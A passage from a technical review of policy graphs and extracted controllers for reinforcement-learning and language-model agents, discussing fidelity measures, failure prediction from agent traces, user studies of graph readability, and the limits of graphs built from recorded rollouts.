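This chain does not rely on the Markov assumption, because s and n together contain everything that affects the next step. A program called Storm can then calculate the controller's expected reward or probability of reaching a goal, whereas with a neural network we could only estimate them from simulations.

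The researchers compare two ways of extracting a controller from sampled runs of the trained network. Both use only the network's observations and actions. Alergia, an established algorithm for learning automata, arranges the runs in a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a path. It then merges two nodes if a chi-squared test shows no significant difference between them in the agent's later behaviour. With enough data, Alergia converges to the policy's true controller if a finite one exists.

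The alternative is to train a second recurrent network to copy the first one's actions, with its memory restricted to a fixed number of nodes. Picking a single node at random blocks the gradient, so during training the network uses a Gumbel softmax layer, which produces a vector that approximates the choice of one node more closely as training proceeds. Afterwards, the researchers feed every combination of node and observation into this network, which they call self-interpretable, and record the probabilities it produces. The method isn't guaranteed to converge, but the user can set the maximum number of nodes, whereas each extra number in Koul and colleagues' codes triples the possible memory states.

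Each network trained for about 23 minutes, and extraction took another 2 to 8 minutes. The table shows averages over the middle half of ten runs. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are probabilities of success. The final column gives results for SAYNT, a planner that works directly from the model of the environment.

| Task | Environment states | Neural network | Alergia | Gumbel network | SAYNT |
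|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

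The Gumbel controllers had only three memory nodes each, and the Alergia controllers had between 4 and 20. Even a three-node controller can be too large for a person to read, though a computer can still check it. The Evade task has about 158,000 possible observations, so a three-node controller's tables need entries for some 474,000 combinations of node and observation.

The guarantee is also limited to the controller and doesn't cover the network it came from. If the model of the environment is right, an engineer who deploys the controller knows its probability of success. Deploying the network instead means relying on evidence that it performs similarly to the controller.

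Extraction was harder when one policy had to work in many versions of an environment. In a task with moving obstacles and 400 versions, the Gumbel controllers averaged −86.86 in their worst version and the Alergia controllers −158.98. In another task, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. A copy of the network with continuous memory closed the gap, so Hudák and colleagues conclude that the controller's limited memory caused it. Some policies apparently use more memory than a small machine can hold.

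Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, go further and prove that their extracted machines are correct. They train networks to do arithmetic by reading, writing and moving on a grid, much as a child does a sum on paper. The training data record what an expert program reads, writes and does, but not its internal states. From 25 examples of binary addition with at most three digits, a network learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits. The researchers then extracted a discrete controller and proved that it follows the expert's procedure exactly for inputs of any length. Extending the proof to the trained network requires further assumptions, which they support with experiments. These tasks suit the method unusually well because the expert was itself a finite-state machine, whereas a policy trained by trial and error may not be equivalent to any small machine.

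### Agents whose states are text

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries out that action, often by calling a tool such as a search function, and adds the result to a transcript. The transcript is the agent's memory. Two runs almost never produce the same transcript, so the analyst has to decide which parts of it count as the state.

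Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, keep very little. They first replace each message with an activity, usually the name of the tool or command it uses. They then build the machine from successful and failed runs together:

1. Arrange the activity sequences in a tree, with one node for each distinct beginning.
2. Merge all nodes that the agent reaches by the same activity.
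3. Delete any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its node.

In the run "user, search, edit, search, execute", the tree has two search nodes. Merging them creates a loop between search and edit. The finished machine has one node per activity plus a starting node, for a total of 7 to 43 nodes on twelve public datasets.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the machine that produced the runs, and that successful and failed runs alone could not reveal that machine. Both kinds of run are positive examples, meaning sequences the agent can produce. To rule out a candidate machine that allows too much, a learner needs examples of sequences the agent can never produce. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough. Suppose a learner sees an agent search and edit once, then twice, then three times. If it concludes at some point that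 the loop can go on for ever, it will be wrong about an agent that always stops at the longest sequence seen so far, and no later run will correct the mistake. If it never concludes this, it will be wrong about an agent that can loop without limit.

The machines in the previous section avoid this problem in different ways. Alergia also uses how often each continuation occurs. Papazov and colleagues' experts are deterministic, so each recorded action rules out any other action at that point. This does not hold for a language model that samples its answers.

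The simpler graph of which activity follows which is much easier to learn. If it has r transitions and each appears in at least a share p of runs, the chance of missing any of them is at most δ after

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent runs. For 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. A transition that appears in one run in 10,000 would raise the figure to about 69,300, and step 3 could still delete it.

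### Predicting failure from the graph

Almost every new run in Cho and colleagues' datasets followed transitions already in the graph, whether it succeeded or failed, so checking whether a run fits the graph does not show whether it succeeded. Instead, they recorded how often each run visited each node and the message length, error rate and timing there. They added five measures of how unlikely the run's transitions were and trained a classifier on all these measurements.

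AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On new runs, the classifier's reported AUROC was 0.941 for telecom customer service, 0.903 for web tasks, 0.894 for a safety benchmark and 0.799 for SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs.

The graph accounts for only part of the predictive performance. For SWE-agent, simple statistics of the runs gave an AUROC of 0.720. A closer comparison, using the same type of classifier for both feature sets, gave 0.813 for the graph's features and 0.793 for a full set of sequence features. Halfway through a run, the graph's features reached 92 per cent of their final AUROC. This falls to 78 per cent on the fairer measure of improvement over chance (0.5), which was 0.222 at the halfway point and 0.284 at the end.

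A simple monitor that flags SWE-agent runs in which the agent keeps looping had an F1 score of 0.904 after about a third of the run. But 84.3 per cent of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The graph's features had an AUROC of 0.66 at the nearest checkpoint, which better indicates how much an operator could learn that early.

The graph can also help another language model predict the agent's next activity. In retail customer service, a model given only the run so far was right 27.6 per cent of the time. Adding the whole graph to its prompt raised this to 52.2 per cent, but adding only the probable next steps from the current node raised it to 65.1 per cent.

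*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect errors in single steps. Each node in the graph is an action, and each arrow represents the observation between two actions. A neural network uses the graph to check the agent's proposed action for problems such as an unmet precondition or a pointless repetition. If it finds one, the agent receives a warning and can choose again. The detector had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of task and language model, with scores between 62 and 93 per cent, and the warnings raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 14.69 per cent. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the detector still misjudged about a third of the actions.

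### How much of the past the nodes need

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for analysing agents' runs, measured how much knowing an agent's current behaviour helps to predict its next one. Four agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, judged 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in source code, producing 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps in total. Dar used text patterns to sort the steps into 29 behaviours, based on the tool used, what the agent said it was doing, the kind of file or code it was looking at and, for verdicts, the reason it gave.

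A coarser version with eight behaviours shows recognisable habits. Gemini 3 Pro alternates between locating code and reading code away from the flagged line. Claude and DeepSeek often consult a list of vulnerability patterns just before giving a verdict, which the Gemini agents rarely do.

With 29 behaviours, knowing the current one reduced the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 bits to 3.3 on new runs, equivalent to narrowing about 18 equally likely options to about 10. Also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. An analyst therefore loses little by drawing only transitions between consecutive behaviours, although most of the uncertainty about the next behaviour remains.

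The agents' memory may still matter despite this result. In the robot's corridor, the previous observation is always more corridor, so it doesn't help predict the turn, which depends entirely on the sign. The data also limit what the test can detect. There are 841 possible pairs of behaviours, so even with all four agents combined, each pair has only about 100 steps on average for estimating what comes next.

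A longer history did help in Cho and colleagues' data. For SWE-agent, knowing the last activity reduced the uncertainty from 2.85 bits to 1.07, and also using earlier activities reduced it to 0.69. How many earlier steps matter evidently depends on the task and on how the analyst defines the behaviours.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, asked whether the order of states helps to predict success. They collected 50 runs of each task, turned the text of every action and observation into a list of 3,072 numbers, and clustered the steps of each task separately. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves out steps that fit nowhere, which the researchers put in one extra state. Each run then became a path through the task's states. A simple classifier learned to predict the outcome from about 33 runs per task, using single states, pairs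 of consecutive states or sequences of up to five. The table averages its AUROC over three language models:

| Benchmark | Single states | Also pairs | Sequences of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Function calling (BFCLv3) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Medical diagnosis (AgentClinic) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The nodes a run visits are therefore informative, but the transitions between them add almost no information. Using pairs of nodes gave a clear improvement in only one of the nine combinations of benchmark and model. Order may matter more than the table suggests, because with so few runs per task, many sequences occur too rarely for a classifier to learn from them.

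Gill and colleagues also trained a network on many tasks at once to make predictions from the numbers without a graph. It scored between 0.925 and 0.950 on customer service tasks. A version for unfinished runs stopped a run only when it was at least 90 per cent confident in its prediction. It stopped 45 per cent of customer service runs early, and its predictions were correct for 84 per cent of those.

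### Habits of a system on given tasks

All of these graphs describe how a language model, its tools and its instructions together tend to work on a particular set of tasks. The tasks may shape the graph more than the model does. Dar compared how often each behaviour occurred in different runs, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Runs by different models on the same warning scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.29 for runs by the same model on different warnings and 0.23 for unrelated runs.

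Cho and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from customer service runs by four language models, because one graph built from all the runs could reproduce each model's runs perfectly. That result is almost inevitable, since the graph contains nearly every transition that any of the models made. Their stronger evidence is that graphs built separately for each model shared 80 to 92 per cent of their main transitions, and that a failure predictor trained on one model had an average AUROC of 0.786 on another, compared with 0.877 on the same model.

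Predictions carry over less well to a different kind of task. When Gill and colleagues tested their network on a benchmark outside its training data, it did no better than an untrained network. A graph of an agent's runs on retail complaints is therefore weak evidence about how the same agent would behave when fixing software.

The graphs also leave out the judgement a model makes within a step. In Dar's data, pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning had behaved almost as similarly as pairs that agreed, with similarity differing by only 0.022. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same vulnerability pattern, but one called the code vulnerable and the other called the warning a false alarm. Grouping the verdicts by what the code was about was more informative. All four agents were right only about a quarter of the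 time on flaws in web page code, but nearly always right on code they identified as third-party or not in use.

Medical diagnosis is an extreme case because a model can often name the disease from what it already knows. Gill and colleagues stopped the agents from ordering tests and found no confirmed drop in success in 62 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

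## How well the graph predicts the agent, for programs and for people

People use a policy graph to predict which action an agent will take, where it will go next and how likely it is to fail. Fidelity is how closely these predictions match what the agent does. A graph with correct counts can still have low fidelity, as a variation on the lander example shows.

Over 100 episodes, the lander left the tilt node 29 times, having arrived 20 times from start and 9 times from hover. If craft that tilt at the start of an episode are usually spinning fast, 19 of those 20 might crash, while all 9 that tip over from a hover might only wobble and recover. Every count would stay the same, as would the overall crash rate of 19 per cent. The graph would still give hover a crash risk of 6.8 per cent, even though no craft that reached hover crashed.

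| Prediction | Graph | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crash on the next move from tilt | 0.66 | 0.66 on average (0.95 after start, 0 after hover) |
| Crash within two moves of start | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Crash within two moves of hover | 0.066 | 0 |
| Eventual crash from hover | 0.068 | 0 |
| Eventual crash from start | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The analyst can repair the graph by splitting tilt into two nodes according to where the craft came from:

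c(tilt after start) = 19/20 × 1 + 1/20 × c(hover)

c(tilt after hover) = c(hover)

c(hover) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × c(tilt after hover)

The last two lines give c(hover) = 0.1 × c(hover), so c(hover) must be zero. The risk is then 0.95 for a craft that starts tilted and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 from start, so all the figures are now right.

The repair adds only one node and one arrow here, but it can add many more in larger graphs. If a graph has 20 nodes with three arrows out of each, splitting every node by its origin can produce 60 nodes, and splitting by the last two origins can produce 180. For the lander, the split is clearly justified, because the recoveries would fall this unevenly only about once in a million times if origin made no difference. But nine recoveries in a row are weak evidence that the risk after hover is exactly zero, since a true crash rate of 28 per cent would still produce that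 streak one time in 20.

*Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) describes a formal test for mixed nodes, which Dean and Givan proposed in 1997. Their algorithm starts by grouping states that give the same reward for every action. It then checks whether each cluster is stable, meaning that any two states s and s′ in it have the same total probability of moving into each cluster C, whatever the action a:

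Σ T(s, a, u) = Σ T(s′, a, u), summed over all states u in C

The algorithm splits any cluster that fails the test. For a fixed policy, the test only has to consider the actions that policy takes. The tilt node would fail because fast-spinning craft are likely to move to the crashed node, while wobbling craft have no probability of moving there. If every cluster passed, the Markov assumption would hold exactly. But the test requires the transition probabilities of every exact state, which analysts cannot estimate from rollouts when states are continuous, so they have to measure how wrong the graph's predictions are.

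### Four measures that can disagree

The most common measure is next-action match, the share of time steps on which the agent takes the action that the graph predicts:

match = (1/N) Σₜ 1[aₜ = â(zₜ)]

Here zₜ is the agent's node at time t, â(z) is the most frequent recorded action in node z, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A high score can be easy to get, because a graph with a single node scores 70 per cent if a lander leaves its engines off 70 per cent of the time. When a policy chooses between two engines with equal probability, no graph can predict more than half of its choices on average, so a low score is unavoidable. The test is circular if the analyst uses the agent's action to decide which node a new state belongs to, which is a particular risk with methods that group states by action.

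Multi-step prediction tests the arrows as well as the nodes. If μ lists the probabilities that the agent is now in each node, and P is the matrix of transition probabilities, then the graph's predicted probabilities after n moves are μPⁿ. In the lander example, the original graph's prediction is right at n = 1, because P was calculated from counts of single moves, but wrong at n = 2.

A third measure is the error in value or risk, usually the root-mean-square difference between a node's estimate and the correct figure for the agent's situation. The error in the lander's crash risks is 0.17, weighted by the number of departures. Giving every node the overall crash rate of 0.19 produces an error of 0.26, so the graph is better than no graph, but its estimates are still far off.

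Finally, an analyst can build a surrogate agent that takes the action the graph gives for its current node, and compare its score with the original agent's. Bekkemoen and Langseth tested their hyperstates this way. The surrogate's mistakes affect which states it reaches next, so this test can expose errors that are rare but disastrous.

However, a graph can do well on both action-based measures and still get risk wrong. Suppose the lander fires its main engine in every tilted state and takes a single action throughout each of the other nodes. The next-action match is then 100 per cent and the surrogate behaves exactly like the agent, but the graph's crash risk for hover is still wrong. An analyst looking for failures therefore needs to test the graph's multi-step predictions or its risk estimates.

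### Predicting actions several steps ahead

Topin and Veloso ran a multi-step test on their Abstract Policy Graphs, again using 100 factory tasks with 15 items each. They built every graph from transitions covering half of the non-terminal states. For 1,000 trajectories per task, they predicted the distribution of the agent's actions n steps ahead and compared it with the true distribution.

In tasks without chance, the predictions were consistently correct. In two sets of tasks where components sometimes survived being used, accuracy fell steadily but never sharply as n increased. Topin and Veloso conclude that the Markov assumption is reasonable and attribute the decline to averaging the transition probabilities within each node. The lander example has the same kind of error, since its averages are correct for the next move but misleading for later ones.

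The result is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how demanding the test was. Topin and Veloso report the proportion of actions on which the two distributions agree. If they counted each of the 15 actions separately, a prediction that gave all its probability to the wrong action would still match the true distribution on the 13 actions that have zero probability in both, and score 87 per cent. The test also had no simple baseline, such as the overall frequency of each action at that point in an episode. It measured only actions, so it does not show whether the graphs predict success.

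### Putting the graph in control

Climent and colleagues, the Barcelona group, tested their Cart Pole graphs with surrogate agents. They trained 105 agents, 15 for each of seven training lengths from 10,000 to 70,000 steps, and built a graph for each one. An attempt succeeded if the pole stayed up for 200 steps. Besides the trained agents and their surrogates, they tested two mixtures that chose at random at every step whose action to take. If the graph's actions fit the agent's strategy, mixing them with the agent's own actions should do little harm.

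| What chose the actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | 78.65% |
| Graph | 78.16% |
| Agent or graph, at random | 72.95% |
| Agent or a random action, at random | 5.54% |
| Random actions | 0% |

The controls make this one of the more convincing fidelity tests. Replacing half of the agent's actions with random ones almost always led to failure, so the graph reproduces much of the agent's skill. But the mixture of agent and graph did worse than either alone, which suggests that their actions sometimes conflict.

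In other tests, the surrogates did not match the agents' behavior in detail. Climent and colleagues ran all the policies on the same random scenarios and compared how far the cart moved per step. The rank correlation between agent and surrogate was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the pole's movement, which depends less directly on the actions, it was 0.55. The surrogates also failed unusually often between about steps 25 and 50. Climent and colleagues attribute this to situations where the pole is far from upright and the predicates are too coarse. They conclude that the graph describes the agent's general strategy but may not explain a particular run precisely.

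The similar success rates could mislead an analyst looking for failures. The agents failed in about 21 per cent of runs and the surrogates in about 22 per cent, but these figures would be possible even if the two never failed in the same scenario. With 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the surrogates succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while the agents always stayed below 80 per cent. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph generalises well, but a surrogate that outperforms its agent leaves out some of the agent's mistakes, probably because it always takes the most frequent action in each node. A better statistic for finding failures would be the share of the agent's failures that the surrogate repeats.

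### Fidelity and the size of the graph

Liu and colleagues measured next-action match for CAPS graphs in five tasks: Blackjack, Taxi, Mountain Car and two grid worlds. For each task they simulated about 2,000 time steps and averaged the results over 10 graphs. CAPS matched or beat both Abstract Policy Graphs and the clusters of Zahavy and colleagues in every task except Cliffworld, one of the grid worlds. There the agent's behaviour was so regular that an Abstract Policy Graph could in effect store the action for each state. CAPS did about equally well for agents trained with PPO and with DQN.

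Liu and colleagues do not mention keeping the graphs the same size, so it is unclear how much the clustering itself contributed to the results. When they increased the number of nodes in a CAPS graph, both the value error and the entropy of the actions within each node fell. A method that produces more nodes therefore has an advantage apart from how it groups states.

Peng and colleagues found that larger clusters went with higher fidelity in *ATA*, which trains an agent on groups of states and then clusters the groups. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but both can be true. Splitting nodes can only improve the fit to the data that produced the graph, but small nodes may predict new states badly because each has few examples. For example, a CAPS graph with 20 nodes built from 500 time steps has an average of only 25 time steps per node.

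ATA's fidelity was up to 26.63 per cent higher than that of the best earlier method. Part of this gain comes from the agent being more predictable, because ATA trains its own agent. The figure therefore does not show that ATA's clusters would describe an existing agent better than those of CAPS.

### When the agent is attacked or made safer

Fidelity matters most for agents that face danger, but the results for these agents are much weaker. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) extends CAPS by adding two figures to each node: the expected task reward and the expected cost of breaking a safety rule, such as hitting a wall. Separately trained networks estimate both figures for individual states, and each node shows the average over its states.

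The researchers tested graphs of five agents in Navigation 2, a task in which the agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The plain agent, trained with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, counts twice, once undisturbed and once under an attack at a 50 per cent rate. Two safer agents, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, have a separate safety policy that can take over from the task policy. A third, SQRL, learned the task and safety together. Each column averages five graphs, tested on about 2,000 time steps.

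| Measure | SAC | SAC under attack | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action match | 63.4% | 42.8% | 34.25% | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Match on which policy acts | – | – | 59.2% | 94.7% | – |
| Risk error | 44.5% | 43.1% | 33.2% | 48.4% | 62.8% |
| Task reward error | 30.4% | 39.2% | 32.6% | 27.4% | 25.6% |

Shefin and colleagues state in their introduction that the graphs have less than 33.5 per cent error in risk estimation, even under attack. In the table, only AdvExRL has an error that low. The risk error for the other four ranges from 43.1 to 62.8 per cent, and the average of all five is 46.4 per cent.

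The SQRL graph's risk error of 62.8 per cent is hard to interpret because the researchers' description of the test does not say what they divide the root mean squared error by to normalise it. If they divide by the full range of the risk values, predicting the average risk for every state would give an error of at most 50 per cent, so the graph would be less accurate than that simple prediction. If they divide by the standard deviation, the same prediction would give an error of 100 per cent, and the graph would be of some use. The reference values also appear to be estimates, not counts of actual collisions. If so, a low error would show that a node's average represents its states well, but not that the average or the estimates predict accidents reliably.

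The other measures need baselines too. Shefin and colleagues note that RRL-MF's task policy took most of the actions, so always guessing "task policy" might have done about as well as the graph's 94.7 per cent. For AdvExRL, always guessing the more active policy would score at least 50 per cent, not far below the graph's 59.2. Actions in Navigation 2 are continuous, so the action match depends on how finely the researchers divided them. With four equally likely categories, random guesses would match 25 per cent of the time, and the safer agents' 32 to 34 per cent would be a small improvement.

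The ranking of the agents is still informative because all five performed the same task. The graph predicted the undisturbed plain agent about twice as well as the three safer ones. This may be because a safer agent changes its behaviour within a small region near an obstacle, and a node that covers the whole region mixes normal driving with evasion. If so, the graphs are least accurate about the evasion that makes these agents safer.

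### Reading an action off a graph

A graph that predicts the agent well is still of little use if people cannot read it. Liu and colleagues tested how well people could read such graphs with 163 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one scene from Mountain Car, with either no graph or one of three kinds of graph. Those with a graph first had to find the node that matched the scene. The researchers then revealed the right node and asked which action the agent would probably take next.

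| Graph shown | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

CAPS did far better than the other graphs, with 70 per cent against 16 among all participants, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The abstract gives a larger gap, 80 per cent against 10, but those figures match the results for the 20 slowest responses in each group.

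It is less clear from the study why CAPS did best. Only the CAPS graphs had descriptions in words, so a worker with another graph had little chance of recognising a node such as "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly". Putting the same kind of labels on all three graphs would have shown whether the clusters made any difference. The study is therefore strong evidence for labelling nodes in words, but only weak evidence for the way CAPS groups states.

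Without a graph, only one person in 33 chose correctly, although random guessing among the car's three actions would have been right about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues selected Mountain Car because the agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive, and they picked the three scenes by hand. Most people probably assumed that the car should accelerate towards the goal. The 28 per cent for Abstract Policy Graphs is no better than random guessing, and the 47 per cent for Zahavy and colleagues' graph is modestly better.

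Liu and colleagues also showed people CAPS graphs of different sizes. The size selected using their score gave the best combination of readability and low action entropy. Once people had found the right node, at least 90 per cent could name the next action. Finding the node therefore seems to be the hard part, which is another reason to choose labels carefully.

### Confidence is not accuracy

In a second study, Liu and colleagues asked university students how confident they were that they understood an agent, let them put up to three "what if" questions to a CAPS graph, and then asked again. The abstract states that 68.2 per cent became more confident. The tables give lower figures:

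| Task | People | More confident | Less confident | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 51 | 29.4% | 19.6% | 51.0% |
| Mountain Car | 44 | 47.7% | 18.2% | 34.1% |

The source of the 68.2 per cent is unclear. It corresponds to 30 of the 44 people in the Mountain Car study, which is also the number who began at one of the two highest confidence levels. The tables understate the effect in one respect, because people who started at the top of the scale could not become more confident. Of those who could, 75 per cent did in both tasks. But with no comparison group, some of this rise may have come from spending time with the task.

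The students' answers were mostly accurate. In both tasks, over 94 per cent correctly gave the chance of failure from the start, and over 96 per cent named the action in a given node. They did worse when asked how many steps the agent would need, with 60.8 per cent correct in Gridworld and 79.5 per cent in Mountain Car. Students who had been most confident at the outset did worse than average on this question, perhaps because they relied on their own idea of the task instead of the graph. These questions test whether people can find a number on a diagram. If the number is wrong, as it is for the lander's hover node, even a careful reader will be confident in a wrong estimate of the risk.

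Zhang and colleagues asked for opinions instead. They hired 15 people to watch clips of an agent playing, grouped by cluster, and rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person judged two of three games, so each game had about 10 judges.

| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips in a cluster show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
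| Clips match the description of the skill | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| The skills help in understanding the agent's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

The ratings suggest that people can see what the clips in a cluster have in common. They don't show that the clusters help anyone predict the agent, and a score of 4.2 is hard to judge without a comparison. Clips sorted by a simple rule, such as the agent's position on the screen, might also have looked consistent. Asking people to assign unlabelled clips to clusters would have produced an accuracy score to compare with chance.

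In ATA's user study, the method improved the accuracy of people's predictions by an average of 35.7 per cent. As with ATA's fidelity result, part of this gain may come from training an agent that is easier to predict.

### Risk figures, a graph, or both

The largest study, by Shefin and colleagues, compared three kinds of explanation for agents in danger: risk and reward figures for single moments, a CAPS graph, and an xSRL graph that combines the two. Each of the 270 participants saw one kind of explanation for one of the three safer agents, with 30 people in each of the nine combinations. Participants watched videos of an agent succeeding, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a safety mechanism. They then answered what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely, both with and without the mechanism. They also judged which of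 two agents was safer.

| Explanation | Correct for unsafe agents | Correct for safe agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for single moments | 48.14% | 68.88% | 70.0% |
| CAPS graph | 60.37% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL graph | 60.37% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The last column averages the results for the three safer agents. For unsafe agents, both graphs were clearly more helpful than the risk figures alone, and adding the figures to a graph made no difference. For safe agents, xSRL led CAPS by 3.7 percentage points. That is 10 answers out of 270, or about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Shefin and colleagues consider their hypothesis that combining a graph with risk figures works best to be confirmed, but their data support the value of a graph much more strongly than the value of adding risk figures to it.

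In the detailed results for safe agents, the score of 40.2 per cent for people who used a CAPS graph of RRL-MF is almost certainly a misprint. Averaging it with 80 per cent for AdvExRL and 73.3 per cent for SQRL gives 64.5 per cent, not the overall score of 73.7. Thirty people answered three questions each, giving 90 answers, so every percentage should be a multiple of 1/90. The other eight are, after rounding, but 40.2 per cent is not. The overall score corresponds to 199 correct answers out of 270. Subtracting 72 for AdvExRL and 66 for SQRL leaves 61 for RRL-MF, or 67.8 per cent.

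The preprint by Shefin and colleagues and the version published at the AAMAS conference both contain the 40.2 per cent figure. The correction reduces xSRL's lead over a plain CAPS graph for RRL-MF from 38.7 percentage points to 11.1. The researchers claim that people find agents with a separate safety policy easier to understand than SQRL, but an exception remains after the correction, because people using a CAPS graph still did better on SQRL than on RRL-MF.

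The study had no group that saw only the videos. Participants had already watched the agent fail without the safety mechanism and succeed with it, so they could have answered some questions from memory, including which agent was safer. The figures for single moments may have confused people, since only 40 per cent of those who saw them for AdvExRL picked the safer agent, which is below chance. In three of the six combinations with a graph, fewer than half of participants reported high confidence in their choice.

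### A test that could settle the question

These studies show that graphs can capture much of an agent's strategy and that people can read well-labelled ones. None shows which way of grouping states predicts an agent best. That would require testing graphs of equal size on unseen runs, against each other and against simple baselines.

The analyst has to hold back whole episodes for the test, because consecutive time steps are so similar that splitting an episode between building and testing would test the graph on near-copies of the data used to build it. In 100 new lander episodes, about 81 craft would pass through hover, and the five-node graph predicts that five or six of them will crash. If none does, the analyst can reject the graph's 6.8 per cent risk, since a correct graph would produce that result only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Smaller risks need far more data, and rejecting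 a predicted risk of 0.1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent level would take about 3,000 episodes through hover without a crash.

Baselines for predicting actions should include always choosing the most common action, repeating the last one, and using a small decision tree trained to copy the agent, with as many leaves as the graph has nodes. Baselines for predicting failures should include the overall failure rate. Bekkemoen and Langseth came closest to a fair comparison of groupings. They applied the same surrogate test to clusters of activations, of state features and of values, but they measured only scores.

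Comparing graphs of equal size matters because an analyst can improve almost any graph by adding nodes. In the lander example, two six-node graphs differ in accuracy depending on which node is split. Splitting tilt by origin corrects the crash risk for hover. If hover is split instead, at least one of the two hover nodes still leads to the mixed tilt node, so its crash risk stays above zero.

A test with people needs the same controls, along with labels of equal quality and scenes drawn at random from runs that include failures. One group should see only videos of the agent, and another a plain list of the nodes with the usual action in each. If people with the list predict the agent's failures as well as people with the graph, the arrows between nodes are not improving those predictions.

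## What a graph built from visited states leaves out

A graph can match new rollouts perfectly and still omit a serious failure, because a failure too rare to appear in the recorded rollouts will probably be missing from the new ones too. Rollouts also don't show the results of actions the agent did not take. Pruning then deletes some recorded transitions, and clustering can put the boundaries between nodes in the wrong place.

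### States that no rollout reached

Suppose an analyst records 500 independent lander episodes and none ends in a crash. The graph has no crash node, so the calculated risk is zero everywhere. But if the true crash rate is p, the chance of seeing no crash is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The highest rate that the recording allows at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

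A lander with that crash rate of 0.6 per cent would crash about 600 times in 100,000 episodes. For more than about 100 episodes, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of episodes:

| Episodes without a failure | Highest failure rate allowed | Failures in 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

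The top row applies to McCalmon and colleagues' Mountain Car graphs, which were built from only four or five episodes. Those may be enough to show how the agent usually climbs the hill, but they give almost no information about how often it fails. The limit also holds only for the recorded conditions, so half a million episodes in still air would not rule out frequent crashes in gusts.

A graph that shows some failures may still be missing others. Suppose the lander can crash in ten different ways, each occurring in one episode in 1,000. Each has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in 500 episodes, so on average a graph built from those episodes will show only about four of the ten. A reader who sees a well-marked failure region may assume it is complete.

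*StructRL* (Nowak, 2026) describes a training method that builds a graph from a learning agent's experience and uses it to guide the agent. Nowak calls a transition that is missing from the graph unsupported, not impossible. Observed transitions are much stronger evidence. If the environment involves no chance and the grouping of states is sound, the agent can follow any path of observed transitions, even one pieced together from several episodes. The shortest possible path to a goal is therefore no longer than the shortest observed one. Likewise, if the shortest observed path to a crash has 40 steps, a crash is possible within 40 steps, and there may be a shorter, unrecorded path.

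### Actions the agent did not take

When a node groups many states, comparing the outcomes of different actions from that node can mislead, because the agent may have taken those actions in different states. Suppose the agent fires a side engine in 20 mild tilts and recovers from 18 of them, and fires the main engine in 10 severe tilts and recovers from two. If all 30 tilts share a node, the graph would show a 90 per cent recovery rate for the side engine and 20 per cent for the main engine. But the agent may fire the main engine only in tilts where the side engine would fail.

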